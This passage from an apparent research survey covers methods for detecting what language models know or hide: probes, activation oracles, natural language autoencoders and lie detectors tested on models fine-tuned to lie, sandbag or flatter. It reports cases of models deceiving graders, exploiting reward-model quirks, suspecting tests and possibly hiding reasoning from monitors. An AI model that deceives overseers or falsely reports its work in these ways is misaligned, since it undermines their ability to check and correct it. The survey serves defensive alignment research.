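Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual tests have made these methods look better than they are. In the usual test sets, truth is often the most prominent difference between examples, about half the examples are true, and every question has an answer that the model can work out. The researchers built test sets that lacked each of these properties in turn. They used the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, without the further training that turns a model into a chatbot.

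The researchers compared probes with prompting methods. The probes included CCS, one that looks for the direction in which the "yes" and "no" activations differ most, and one trained only on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger. One of the prompting methods, bootstrapping, was a substitute for Internal Coherence Maximization that takes less compute. The model labels some examples, sees those labels in its next prompt, labels the examples again, and so on. For comparison, the researchers also ran methods that had the true answers.

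For the first challenge, they took school maths problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and made a randomly chosen one of the two stand out. When the prompt mentioned a professor who agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra exclamation marks and question marks usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The professor was probably the most prominent of these features to the model. This is a concern for the SmartVault, where what a viewer would believe is also likely to be very prominent.

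The second test of this challenge used politicians' statements that fact-checkers had rated. The researchers prompted the model to judge either whether a statement was left-wing or whether it was factually correct. Every method gave labels that fitted politics better than accuracy when the prompt was about politics, and nearly all of them still did when it was about accuracy. In a test on online comments, most methods' labels also matched toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt was about sexual explicitness. The methods found something real in the model each time, but often not what the researchers had asked for.

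The second challenge was unbalanced data. Someone looking for malicious code will usually have many examples of harmless code and very few of malicious code. The researchers used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran malware, and trained each method on sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. They measured the results by AUROC, which is the chance that a method rates a random safe sequence as safer than a random malicious one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

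With 99% or 100% safe training data, only the probe that had learned from comparisons of numbers scored above 0.75. It scored 0.87 on the larger Llama, and the imbalance couldn't hurt it because it never saw the unbalanced data. It scored only 0.67 on the smaller Llama, where CCS with balanced data reached 0.75. Even these scores may be inflated, because a weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none of the commands in the malicious ones. A method could therefore have scored well partly by recognising the weaker model's writing.

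On the maths problems, CCS did at least as well when every solution in the training set was wrong as it did with balanced data. This is odd because, when every solution is wrong, every "yes" statement is false and every "no" statement is true, so subtracting each group's average should remove the information about truth along with the information about which word was used. Training only on correct solutions should be equally harmful for the same reason, and in that case CCS did much worse. Canavan and colleagues call the result with all-wrong solutions surprising and do not explain it.

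The third challenge was questions with no right answer. The researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores and opinions something in between. The researchers calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the maths. If maths solutions score +1 or −1 and every opinion scores 0, the measure is 100%. If the opinions also score +1 or −1 in the same proportions, it is 50%. No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. Bootstrapping ranked the maths solutions well but gave the political opinions scores that were about as extreme. CCS partly sorted the examples by which collection they came from.

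### Why combining the methods helped only in part

Canavan and colleagues had two hopes for doing better. The first was that combining an unsupervised method with a set of easy labelled examples might keep the prominent features that are also about truth. The unsupervised method finds features that are prominent in the hard examples, including some unrelated to truth, while the labelled examples show what truth looks like on other material. The second hope was that truth would be among the hundred or so most prominent features, even if it wasn't the most prominent.

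For the first hope, they trained one probe on the CCS loss and the easy labels together. For the second, they built committees of 128 or 256 probes. Some committees used a form of majority vote, while others gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy examples. The weighting formula gives a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy set about 55 times the weight of one that performs at chance.

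Committees built from the most prominent directions helped with the politicians' statements. They were the only unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods whose labels matched the statements' accuracy better than their politics when the question was about accuracy. But no combination did well on all three challenges. For example, one of the weighted committees was mediocre at the maths when maths and politics were mixed.

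The way the committees work suggests some reasons. A majority vote follows whatever most members track, so it fails when only a minority track the truth. Weighting members by how they do on easy examples can favor that minority, but it rewards only what helps on those examples. Comparisons of two numbers don't mention a professor or politics, so they can't train a probe to ignore either. A probe that mixes truth with politics could score very well on the comparisons and still mislabel examples involving a politician.

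The study didn't cover fine-tuning on unsupervised labels, as Internal Coherence Maximization does, or models that deliberately interfere with the reading. Its results therefore don't show that unsupervised methods must fail, but they do show how a failure could go unnoticed. The researchers had the fact-checkers' ratings, so they could see that a method had labelled politics instead of accuracy. Someone using the same method to look for crimes that people can't recognise would have no such ratings, and the labels would look orderly even if the method had labelled the wrong thing.

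### Activation oracles

A probe tests for one thing, which researchers have to choose in advance. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations, so someone could ask it "What is this model hiding?" without first building a probe for the answer.

The oracle and the model under study are usually the same language model with different adapters. Researchers run the model under study on some text and save its activations at a few positions. They give the oracle a prompt with one blank position for each saved activation, followed by a question. At each blank, they rescale the saved activation to the length of the oracle's own activation, then add the two. Karvonen and colleagues published a widely used version in 2025, trained on about a million examples of tasks that included answering questions about a model's instructions and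 predicting the text around the saved activations.

In the standard test, researchers fine-tune a model to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle must name the word from the model's activations alone. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on 6,000 such questions each, with 20 possible words. In the table, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

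| Oracle built on | Correct in free text | Correct when choosing among the 20 words | AUROC of the confidence it writes | AUROC of its probability for the chosen word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.96 |

Guessing would be right 5% of the time, so the oracles do recover words that the models never wrote. But their reported confidence doesn't show which answers are right. The Gemma-2-9B oracle reported 100% confidence on almost every question and was right about a fifth of the time. The Qwen3.6-27B oracle was more confident on average when it was wrong than when it was right.

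The oracle's probabilities still contained useful information about confidence. Most of its wrong free-text answers were words like "secret" and "password", or were empty. When the researchers compared its probabilities for the 20 candidate words, the right word ranked first in a third to a half of these failed cases. This method works only if the auditor can list the possible answers, which isn't possible when looking for an unknown hidden goal.

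Such an auditor can ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that an oracle's single answers in the secret-word game were right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers kept only the answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94.3% were right. This meant discarding about four-fifths of the questions, which is reasonable for someone who wants a few good leads.

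Bauer and colleagues also describe a problem with the tests, which they call text inversion. An oracle might use the activations to reconstruct the nearby text, then answer from that text. It would seem to read the model's thoughts but give an auditor only information that was already in the text. The secret-word game mostly avoids this problem because the word isn't in the text.

Bauer and colleagues created new training data by having another model split a piece of written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part. The question was meant to be hard to answer from the words of the first part, but might be answerable from the activations behind them. This was the most useful of several changes that together raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance. The improved oracle was less vague, but they say it still often invents things.

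### An oracle with a blind spot

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that oracles gave worse results when trained on the model under investigation. They fine-tuned models to each hide one of five words, trained an oracle on each model's activations, and then asked the oracles to name the words.

The effect was clearest for models that still gave helpful hints. A general oracle, trained on the original model, named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. An oracle trained on a model hiding "leaf", for example, was especially bad at reporting "leaf".

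A simple probe could still find the word in the oracle's own activations, so the information had reached the oracle but didn't make it into its answer. A plausible explanation is that the hidden word was present in all the training activations whatever the question was, so the oracle learned to treat it as background.

For models that had learned to refuse questions about the secret, every oracle did worse and the differences between them were smaller, but specialised training still gave no reliable advantage. An auditor therefore can't treat an oracle's failure to mention something as evidence that it is absent, and would benefit from comparing oracles with different training.

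### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Oracles need training questions with known answers, which limits what they can learn. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does without them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for several of Anthropic's Claude models. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives an activation and describes it in a few short paragraphs. A second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The researchers train both to make the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version as small as possible:

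error = ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

where *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* is the rebuilt one. They report the results on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect copy. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A verbalizer could hide a code in its phrasing, as could the reporters that many of ARC's prizewinners proposed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning. They think a code would probably develop with enough training pressure. They first trained the verbalizer on summaries that another Claude model had written, so that its descriptions would start out readable. In some early runs without this step, the descriptions turned into gibberish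 even as the reconstructions improved.

NLAs have since revealed several things that models had not said. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. In one such conversation, the NLA descriptions kept referring to a Russian speaker well before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious clue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected faulty training examples, and found some that paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language.

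In another case, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros in a piece of code. It used one anyway and added a line to the code saying that it had used none. The descriptions of its activations referred to misleading whoever was grading the task.

NLAs also helped with the hidden-goal model, which had learned to exploit invented quirks of reward models. The researchers had another AI investigate it, and the investigator succeeded if it worked out that the model knew it was exploiting such quirks. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), investigators with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data, while those with other tools succeeded less than 3% of the time. Some of the NLA's descriptions named the fictitious study in which the quirks appeared, though the NLA's own training data did not include it.

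This is a success, but the investigators failed in at least 85% of attempts. The result also depended on which layer they read. An NLA for a later layer picked up individual quirks but not the idea that connected them. An investigator that could search the invented documents directly did well without any NLA.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested more directly whether descriptions reveal knowledge that a model can't report. They gave Qwen3-8B blog posts, old books and essays by learners of English, and asked for the blogger's age group, the period of the book and the essay writer's native language. They then asked the model again, showing it NLA descriptions of its activations instead of the text. The model did better with the descriptions for nearly all of the 32 ways they phrased the question.

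The model had probably picked up these facts to help it predict the next word, but had never learned to state them. The verbalizer is also a language model, so it might have inferred some of them itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B when both had only the text, so the same questions wouldn't reveal much hidden knowledge in a stronger model.

### Descriptions that are wrong

NLA descriptions often contain details that aren't in the text the model was reading. For a passage on Korean history, one named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than specific details, and that claims that recurred at several points in a text were more likely to be true. They advise looking for repeated themes and confirming anything important by another method. Auditors are most interested in claims about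 the model's private reasoning, but they can't check those claims against the text.

Training would allow this because it rewards the verbalizer when the reconstructor can rebuild the activation, and a false description can be good enough for that. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that rebuilding an activation shows that the text contained enough information, not that it described the activation faithfully. Similarly, a witness who describes "the tall man in the red coat" may let the police pick out the right person even if the coat was orange.

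*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) supports the argument with an experiment on a stand-in for the reconstructor. Given a description, the stand-in picked the matching activation out of 40 in 95.0% of cases, and in 94.9% after the researchers made one claim in each description false. The false claim moved the rebuilt activation only 0.06 degrees further from the original, while a description of a different activation moved it 23.86 degrees. A reward based on reconstruction error would therefore hardly distinguish a true description from one containing a false claim.

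Researchers disagree about whether training increases confabulation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased under the standard method. They reduced this increase by training for descriptions that distinguish ranges of possible activations, rather than descriptions used to reconstruct a single activation. The two teams used different models and measures, so both could be right about their own NLAs.

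Bazzani and Mossing found that more training can also make descriptions less useful. Scores improved on every test in the first 100 rounds. After that, scores fell for identifying a book's period and for describing how the model had solved a maths problem, even as the rebuilt activations kept getting closer to the originals. They suggest that the verbalizer was replacing information that auditors want with information that helps the reconstructor more.

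They also tried training for accuracy directly, using a second AI as a judge to reward true claims and penalise false ones. This made the descriptions vague when applied throughout training, but applying it for just the last 50 rounds made them substantially more accurate with little loss elsewhere. The judge could check claims only against the text and its likely continuations, and ignored claims about the model's inner state. The hope is again that honesty about what a judge can check will carry over to claims it can't check.

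### How often does Claude suspect a test?

Anthropic has used NLAs to estimate how often its models suspect that they are being tested without saying so. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while writing code, the NLA descriptions showed signs of suspicion 16% of the time. The figure was 26% on a popular set of programming problems and below 1% in ordinary conversations with users.

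These percentages are the share of responses counted as suspicious, not the model's own probabilities. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled descriptions at 50 points in each response and counted the response as suspicious if any of them referred to a test. If each description had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so by mistake, about 5% of responses would be wrongly counted as suspicious. The measure can also be too low. In a simulated blackmail scenario, it showed less suspicion than Claude openly expressed, because 50 points were too few to catch a short remark in a long response.

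The comparisons between conditions are more convincing. When the researchers rewrote test questions to look like ordinary requests, the measure fell or stayed the same in all eleven tests. It rose when they added a pattern that represents being tested to the model's activations, and fell when they subtracted that pattern. The NLA therefore picks up something related to suspicion, even though nobody knows what a reading of 26% means.

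They give two reasons for using the NLA rather than asking Claude afterwards whether it had suspected a test. A direct question can prompt the model to look back over the conversation and notice clues it had missed at the time, and the answer is useful only if the model is honest. A third problem is that the model may be willing to be honest but have no access to what it was thinking.

### Can a model report its own states?

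In 2025, Lindsey at Anthropic tested this by adding the pattern for a concept to Claude models' activations and asking the models whether they noticed anything. They detected the change more often than chance, and several researchers took this as evidence of introspection.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think this conclusion is premature. They set two conditions for introspection. The first is privileged access, which means that the model's report depends on its internal state and not just on the text it received. The second is that the model must represent something *about* that state, such as "somebody has altered my activations", instead of merely reacting to it. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number got too big might be very accurate, but nobody would call that introspection.

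Lindsey's experiment meets the first condition because nothing in the text reveals the change. But every altered trial was also unusual, so a model that detected only that something was odd would give the same answers. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials in which they used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without directly altering its activations. Four open-weight models often reported that someone had tampered with their activations in these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. The team couldn't test the Claude model Lindsey used, which may do better, because it isn't available outside Anthropic.

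Other evidence for introspection fails the first condition. In one experiment, researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, showed the model some examples and asked it to sort the rest. The model did well, but Singh and colleagues matched its performance with a simple classifier that used only the words of each sentence. When they derived the groups from random labels, so that they no longer followed the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the larger group.

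For ELK, the first condition matters more than the second. An auditor who gets a correct report of something hidden in a model's activations doesn't need to know whether the model represents its own states or only reacts to them reliably. But a report based only on the visible text gives the auditor only what another careful reader could have found. Some confessions may be based only on the text, since a model can admit to an error that it spotted by rereading its own answer. Dietz and colleagues attributed about half of the effect they measured to surface cues.

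People also make up explanations for their own behaviour, as psychologists have known since the 1970s, and they usually believe them. A model that did the same would be honest but wrong. To detect the error, an auditor would need evidence that doesn't depend on the model's account. The auditor could, for example, rerun the task with the supposed cause removed, as Anthropic's researchers did with the vodka.

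## Checking whether a model's answer is a lie

A false answer is a lie only if the model believes otherwise, so anyone building or testing a lie detector first needs a way to establish what the model believes.

### When an internal state counts as a belief

Researchers can often infer people's beliefs from their choices. Someone offered a choice between a dollar if it rains tomorrow and a dollar if it snows will pick the outcome they think more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that this doesn't work with a language model, which can't collect the dollar and might not want it. But researchers can read and change a model's activations, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal representation should meet to count as a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

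The first standard is accuracy. The representation should mostly be right about things the model has had ample opportunity to learn, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. Researchers can test this only on settled facts, where truth correlates with other properties, such as being easy to check online. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that were more than 80% accurate on common facts. When they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

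The second is coherence. If the representation marks "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "The dog is to the left of the cup" as true. Researchers can test this without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the representation should mark exactly one of the two as true. Contrast-Consistent Search relies on coherence, but it can find the wrong property, because "most Westerners believe this" is about as coherent as "this is true".

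Uniformity, the third standard, requires the same method of reading beliefs to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Auditors need this standard most, because it would justify training a probe on questions people can answer and then using it on questions nobody can. There is some weak evidence against uniformity, since Marks and Tegmark found that the direction in a model's activations that separated true statements from false ones could differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities.

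The last standard is use, which means that the model must rely on the representation in producing its output. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella on a rainy day. Researchers alter its activations so that it represents "Umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If it now recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that representation as a belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein reject some critics' objection that a language model can't believe anything because all it does is predict the next word. They reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the model earns the reward. Evolution, for example, selected people for reproducing, but people still came to track the truth about many things.

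A harder objection to answer is that a model can represent a claim without believing it. The SmartVault's predictor may represent what the thief and a guard think, because both affect what happens next. If the guard is usually right, the predictor would have a second accurate, coherent and useful representation alongside its own beliefs. Researchers could try to tell the two apart by changing each one. Changing the guard's supposed belief should alter only what the predictor expects the guard to do, while changing the predictor's own belief should also alter its forecast of the diamond. That test requires knowing something about how the model uses its beliefs, which Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge nobody yet understands well.

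### Lies, errors and reflexes

Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model that researchers have fine-tuned to say that the sky is green. Its answer would look the same in three different cases. The model might still believe that the sky is blue, in which case it is lying. It might have come to believe that the sky is green, which would make it sincere but wrong. Or it might have learned to produce the word "green" as a reflex, with no sense of asserting anything false.

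Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, compare such cases with deception in animals. A stick insect fools predators with the shape of its body. A poker player who bluffs is clearly thinking about what an opponent will conclude. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then go out and play. It might understand that whining misleads its owner, or it might just have learned that whining opens the door. One way to find out is to see what the dog does when its owner is obviously sceptical. If it keeps whining in the same way, it is probably acting out of habit.

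Researchers can do something similar with a model by changing the information it has about its listener and checking whether its answer changes. Smith and colleagues care most about strategic deception, where a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. They doubt that testing a detector on reflexes would show much about how well it detects strategic deception, because the two may have little in common inside the model.

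### The MASK test

MASK, the honesty benchmark from Ren and colleagues, has about 1,500 examples, each built around a claim that is clearly true or false.

The researchers first ask the model a neutral question, such as whether living woolly mammoths can be found in the San Diego Zoo. They ask it three times, and for yes-or-no claims they add two related questions. If the answers are inconsistent, they record that the model has no belief about the claim. They then put the model in a situation that rewards a false answer, for example by asking it to speak for a company with something to hide. Another language model identifies which version of the claim each answer supports, and a program compares them. An answer under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the neutral one.

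In Ren and colleagues' 2025 results, lie rates ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. None of the models they reported on stated its belief in more than 46% of cases. The remaining answers were evasive or came from models with no clear belief. The researchers' hand labels for 150 examples matched the automatic labels 86.4% of the time.

Later models have scored much better. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 private examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72.3 out of 100 without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 scores 95.3 with it, and the best score is 96.3. But the score is the percentage of answers that are not lies, which includes evasive answers and cases where the model's belief is missing. These make up roughly 25% to 35% of the total, so a model that scores 95 may have stated its belief in only 60% to 70% of cases. The people who wrote the scenarios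 also tested them on older models to find ones that made the models lie, so the scenarios may be less effective on newer models.

Companies have used MASK to set safety limits. According to the blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI set a limit of 50% dishonest answers and then released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI explained that it didn't expect people to use the model as a general assistant. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* has a section on a version of MASK called MASK-Rectified.

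Smith and colleagues question whether models take the scenarios seriously. In one, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether a facility is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the style of a novel, describing the agent's posture and steady voice before giving the false assurance. When asked who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. If a model treats the prompt as fiction, its false answer may not be a lie, just as an actor isn't lying when he says something false on stage.

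A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. But after most MASK scenarios, Gemini dropped the role as soon as they told it to stop role-playing. MASK would treat both cases alike because it assumes that the model still believes the answer it gave to the neutral question.

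### Thirteen models with beliefs to hide

To test a lie detector, researchers need statements they are confident are lies. Cooney and colleagues looked at seven families of test models that other researchers had trained and published, and thought none provided strong enough evidence of what the models believed.

The developers of three families of models had checked only that their models behaved as intended. Models in one of these families did badly on purpose in tests of their abilities, but their developers thought the models probably didn't see themselves as doing so. The developers of three other families had kept the secret word or triggering phrase out of the training data, so the models couldn't have memorised it, but they could still have learned a habit that involved no belief. The best evidence came from models trained to assume that the user was male or female and to deny knowing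 the user's gender. Even so, when Cooney and colleagues gave new tasks to a model trained to assume the user was female, it treated the user as male 23% of the time.

They therefore trained their own test models on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which write out their reasoning before they answer. There were seven hidden behaviours:

- avoiding requests that might increase animal suffering, such as meat recipes
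- giving uncritical praise to users who seem to work at Anthropic
- making up academic citations about AI safety
- presenting itself as better than rival models
- assuming that the user is female
- assuming that the user is male
- doing badly on maths questions in English, but not in other languages

One behaviour didn't produce consistent lies on the older Qwen model, which left 13 test models. To make each one, the researchers wrote instructions describing the behaviour and collected the model's responses to about 2,000 questions. Another model lightly edited these responses for consistency. The researchers then removed the instructions and fine-tuned the original model on the edited responses, so that it would behave the same way without being told to.

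When someone asks the "female" model to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, the model writes in its reasoning that the user is female, and it uses the feminine form, *allée*, in its translation. When the user asks whether it knows their gender, the model again writes in its reasoning that it knows, and that it should deny knowing. It then answers that it has no such information.

Cooney and colleagues kept only training examples in which the reasoning showed the hidden belief. A model trained on written reasoning could still learn to write those sentences as a reflex, so they also tested the models on tasks unlike any in the training data. The gender models acted on their supposed belief in 60% of cases on the older Qwen and 78% on the newer one. These figures needn't reach 100%, since a good answer may not depend on the user's gender. The maths models wrote about underperforming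 on 94% of new maths questions, including one disguised as a hedge-fund interview puzzle. These tests come close to Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, although they measure behaviour instead of activations.

### Four ways to catch a lie

Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors:

- **The reasoning judge.** GPT-5.5 Pro reads the model's written reasoning and its answer, but not any instructions to lie, and rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10. A rating of 8 or more counts as a lie.
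- **The Apollo probe.** This probe learns from activations recorded while a model completes factual statements, sometimes under instructions to be honest and sometimes under instructions to deceive. To judge a new answer, it averages its scores over the whole answer.
- **The Did-You-Lie probe.** The researchers ask the model whether it lied in its last message and read its activations at the "yes" or "no". Some of the liars in the training data confess and others deny it, so the probe can't rely on the word alone.
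- **Unrelated questions.** The researchers ask 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the suspected lie. A simple classifier looks for a pattern in how strongly the model leans towards "yes" or "no" on each.

They first tested the detectors on lies they had asked models to tell. They took trivia questions that each model could answer correctly and added one of 64 instructions encouraging honesty or one of 64 encouraging lying. All four detectors generally did better on more capable models, across 31 models with 2 billion to about a trillion parameters. The rank correlations between detector performance and model capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71.

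The results on the 13 test models were much worse. The table gives median scores. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
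| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The reasoning judge scored 0.82 on the trained lies.

The Apollo probe's two results on trained lies seem inconsistent because they measure different things. The AUROC of 0.75 shows that the probe still tended to give lies higher scores than honest answers. The other result also depends on the cut-off score for calling an answer a lie, which the researchers had set so that the probe would flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests. That cut-off was wrong for these models, and an auditor would need some known lies from the model under investigation to correct it.

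The researchers who developed the Apollo probe reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues later found an apparent mistake in the code that set the probe's cut-off. After they corrected it, the detection rate was 73.2%.

To test whether the detectors failed because of the fine-tuning or the kind of lie, the researchers gave the instructions for the gender secret to models that had not been fine-tuned. The Did-You-Lie probe still scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its poor results on the fine-tuned models. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions scored close to chance even without fine-tuning, so they seem to detect this kind of lie poorly whether or not the model was fine-tuned to tell it.

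Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weaker hope, which they still consider plausible, is that a detector can be one of several tools in an audit. Even a detector that only picks up general misbehaviour might be enough for that. The stronger hope, which they consider well out of reach, is that a detector can support statements such as "There is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a goal of copying itself elsewhere."

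### Proving a lie already takes a lie detector

The reasoning judge did best partly because it reads the written reasoning, and the researchers had removed training examples whose written reasoning didn't reveal the belief. The judge would not have this advantage with a model that lied without writing down that it was lying.

Choosing different examples wouldn't remove the difficulty. To prove that a model in the test is lying, the test's developers must show that it believes the opposite of what it says, and any method that shows this is already a kind of lie detector. The test therefore can't include the lies that would worry an auditor most, which are those that no known method can detect.

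Smith and colleagues describe a related danger in using a model's written reasoning to label its answers as honest or deceptive. Any deception that the reasoning doesn't mention gets labelled "honest", so a detector that only recognises talk about deceiving people could get a perfect score. They think these labels are sound for current models, which need written reasoning for their most sophisticated deception. More capable models might learn to keep such thoughts out of their written reasoning.

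### From one kind of lie to another

The probes may have failed because their training data contained too few kinds of lie. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings. Some models contradicted facts they had stated earlier, some agreed with a user's mistake, and some chose a bad chess move because they were told in the prompt that playing too well would get them shut down.

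They then fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 models to answer the question "Did you lie?" about their own conversations, using half the kinds of lie for training and the other half for testing. On the kinds used in training, a model's AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model that hadn't been fine-tuned. More varied training data didn't help.

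Detectors worked best on lies similar to those they were trained on. One trained to spot a model falsely denying that it could draw pictures with text characters also did well on chess-playing models that pretended to lack a skill. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

Hopkins and colleagues suggest that some models may not have been lying. In one setting, a star marked the supposedly correct option in a multiple-choice question. Models chose the starred option even when it was wrong, then justified it without mentioning the star. A model might do this because it can't tell what led it to choose that option, in which case its explanation is made up but not meant to deceive. When the researchers had GPT-5 check their labels, about 25% changed, and 46% changed for one type of flattery. A detector trained on such labels may learn to identify each setting instead of detecting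 lies.

Model size helped more than training. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompting, and models of all sizes did better when the researchers asked about "the AI in this conversation" instead of "you". This is encouraging for using a second model to review transcripts. But GPT-5 had also labelled these lies by reading the transcripts, along with information about the right answers. Agreement between two capable models that read the transcripts is weaker evidence than finding a belief that the transcripts don't reveal.

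### Flat-earthers and other characters

When a model plays a flat-earther and says that the Earth is flat, it isn't obvious whether a lie detector should report the character's belief or the model's own. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) counts the statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. It uses this definition because the user reads the same falsehood either way.

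Three models played 15 characters, including an astrologer, a medieval physician and a party member from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. This gave 8,916 responses, half true answers from the ordinary assistant and half false answers in character. Most of the eight existing probes tested seemed to separate the two quite well.

But every false answer followed a prompt such as "You are a staunch flat-earther", and no true answer did, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore placed true and false answers after the same character prompt. They also tested whether probes detect instruction-following instead of truth. For example, they asked a model for 7 + 6 in square brackets and compared "(13)", which is true but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is false but follows it. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B, where a score below 0.5 means the probe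 tends to rate false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| Probe | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo method | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Trained on true and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| The researchers' new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The new probe was trained on simple facts, including some examples in which the instructions called for the wrong answer, so following instructions no longer always meant telling the truth. Its perfect score in the last column is unsurprising, because the researchers designed the training data to separate the two. The 0.976 is more impressive, because the training data included none of these characters.

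There are probably other confusions that nobody has found yet. On Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe scored almost perfectly on the instruction test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt. The new probe has not been tested on long conversations in which a model drifts into a character without being asked.

### A test for concealed knowledge

Police investigators sometimes present a suspect with a detail of the crime among several plausible alternatives and watch for a stronger physical response to the real one. This test doesn't require the suspect to say anything false. Someone who had nothing to do with a burglary has no reason to react more to "a silver watch" than to "a gold ring".

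Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted this idea to multiple-choice questions. The method starts with questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each question, it takes the activations at the end of the correct option and subtracts the average of those at the end of the wrong options. The average of these differences gives a direction:

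*w* = average of (*x*<sub>correct</sub> − mean *x*<sub>wrong</sub>)

For a new question, each option gets the score *x* · *w*, the same kind of weighted sum a linear probe uses. The model seems to represent the highest-scoring option as correct. If it chooses a different option, its answer may be a lie.

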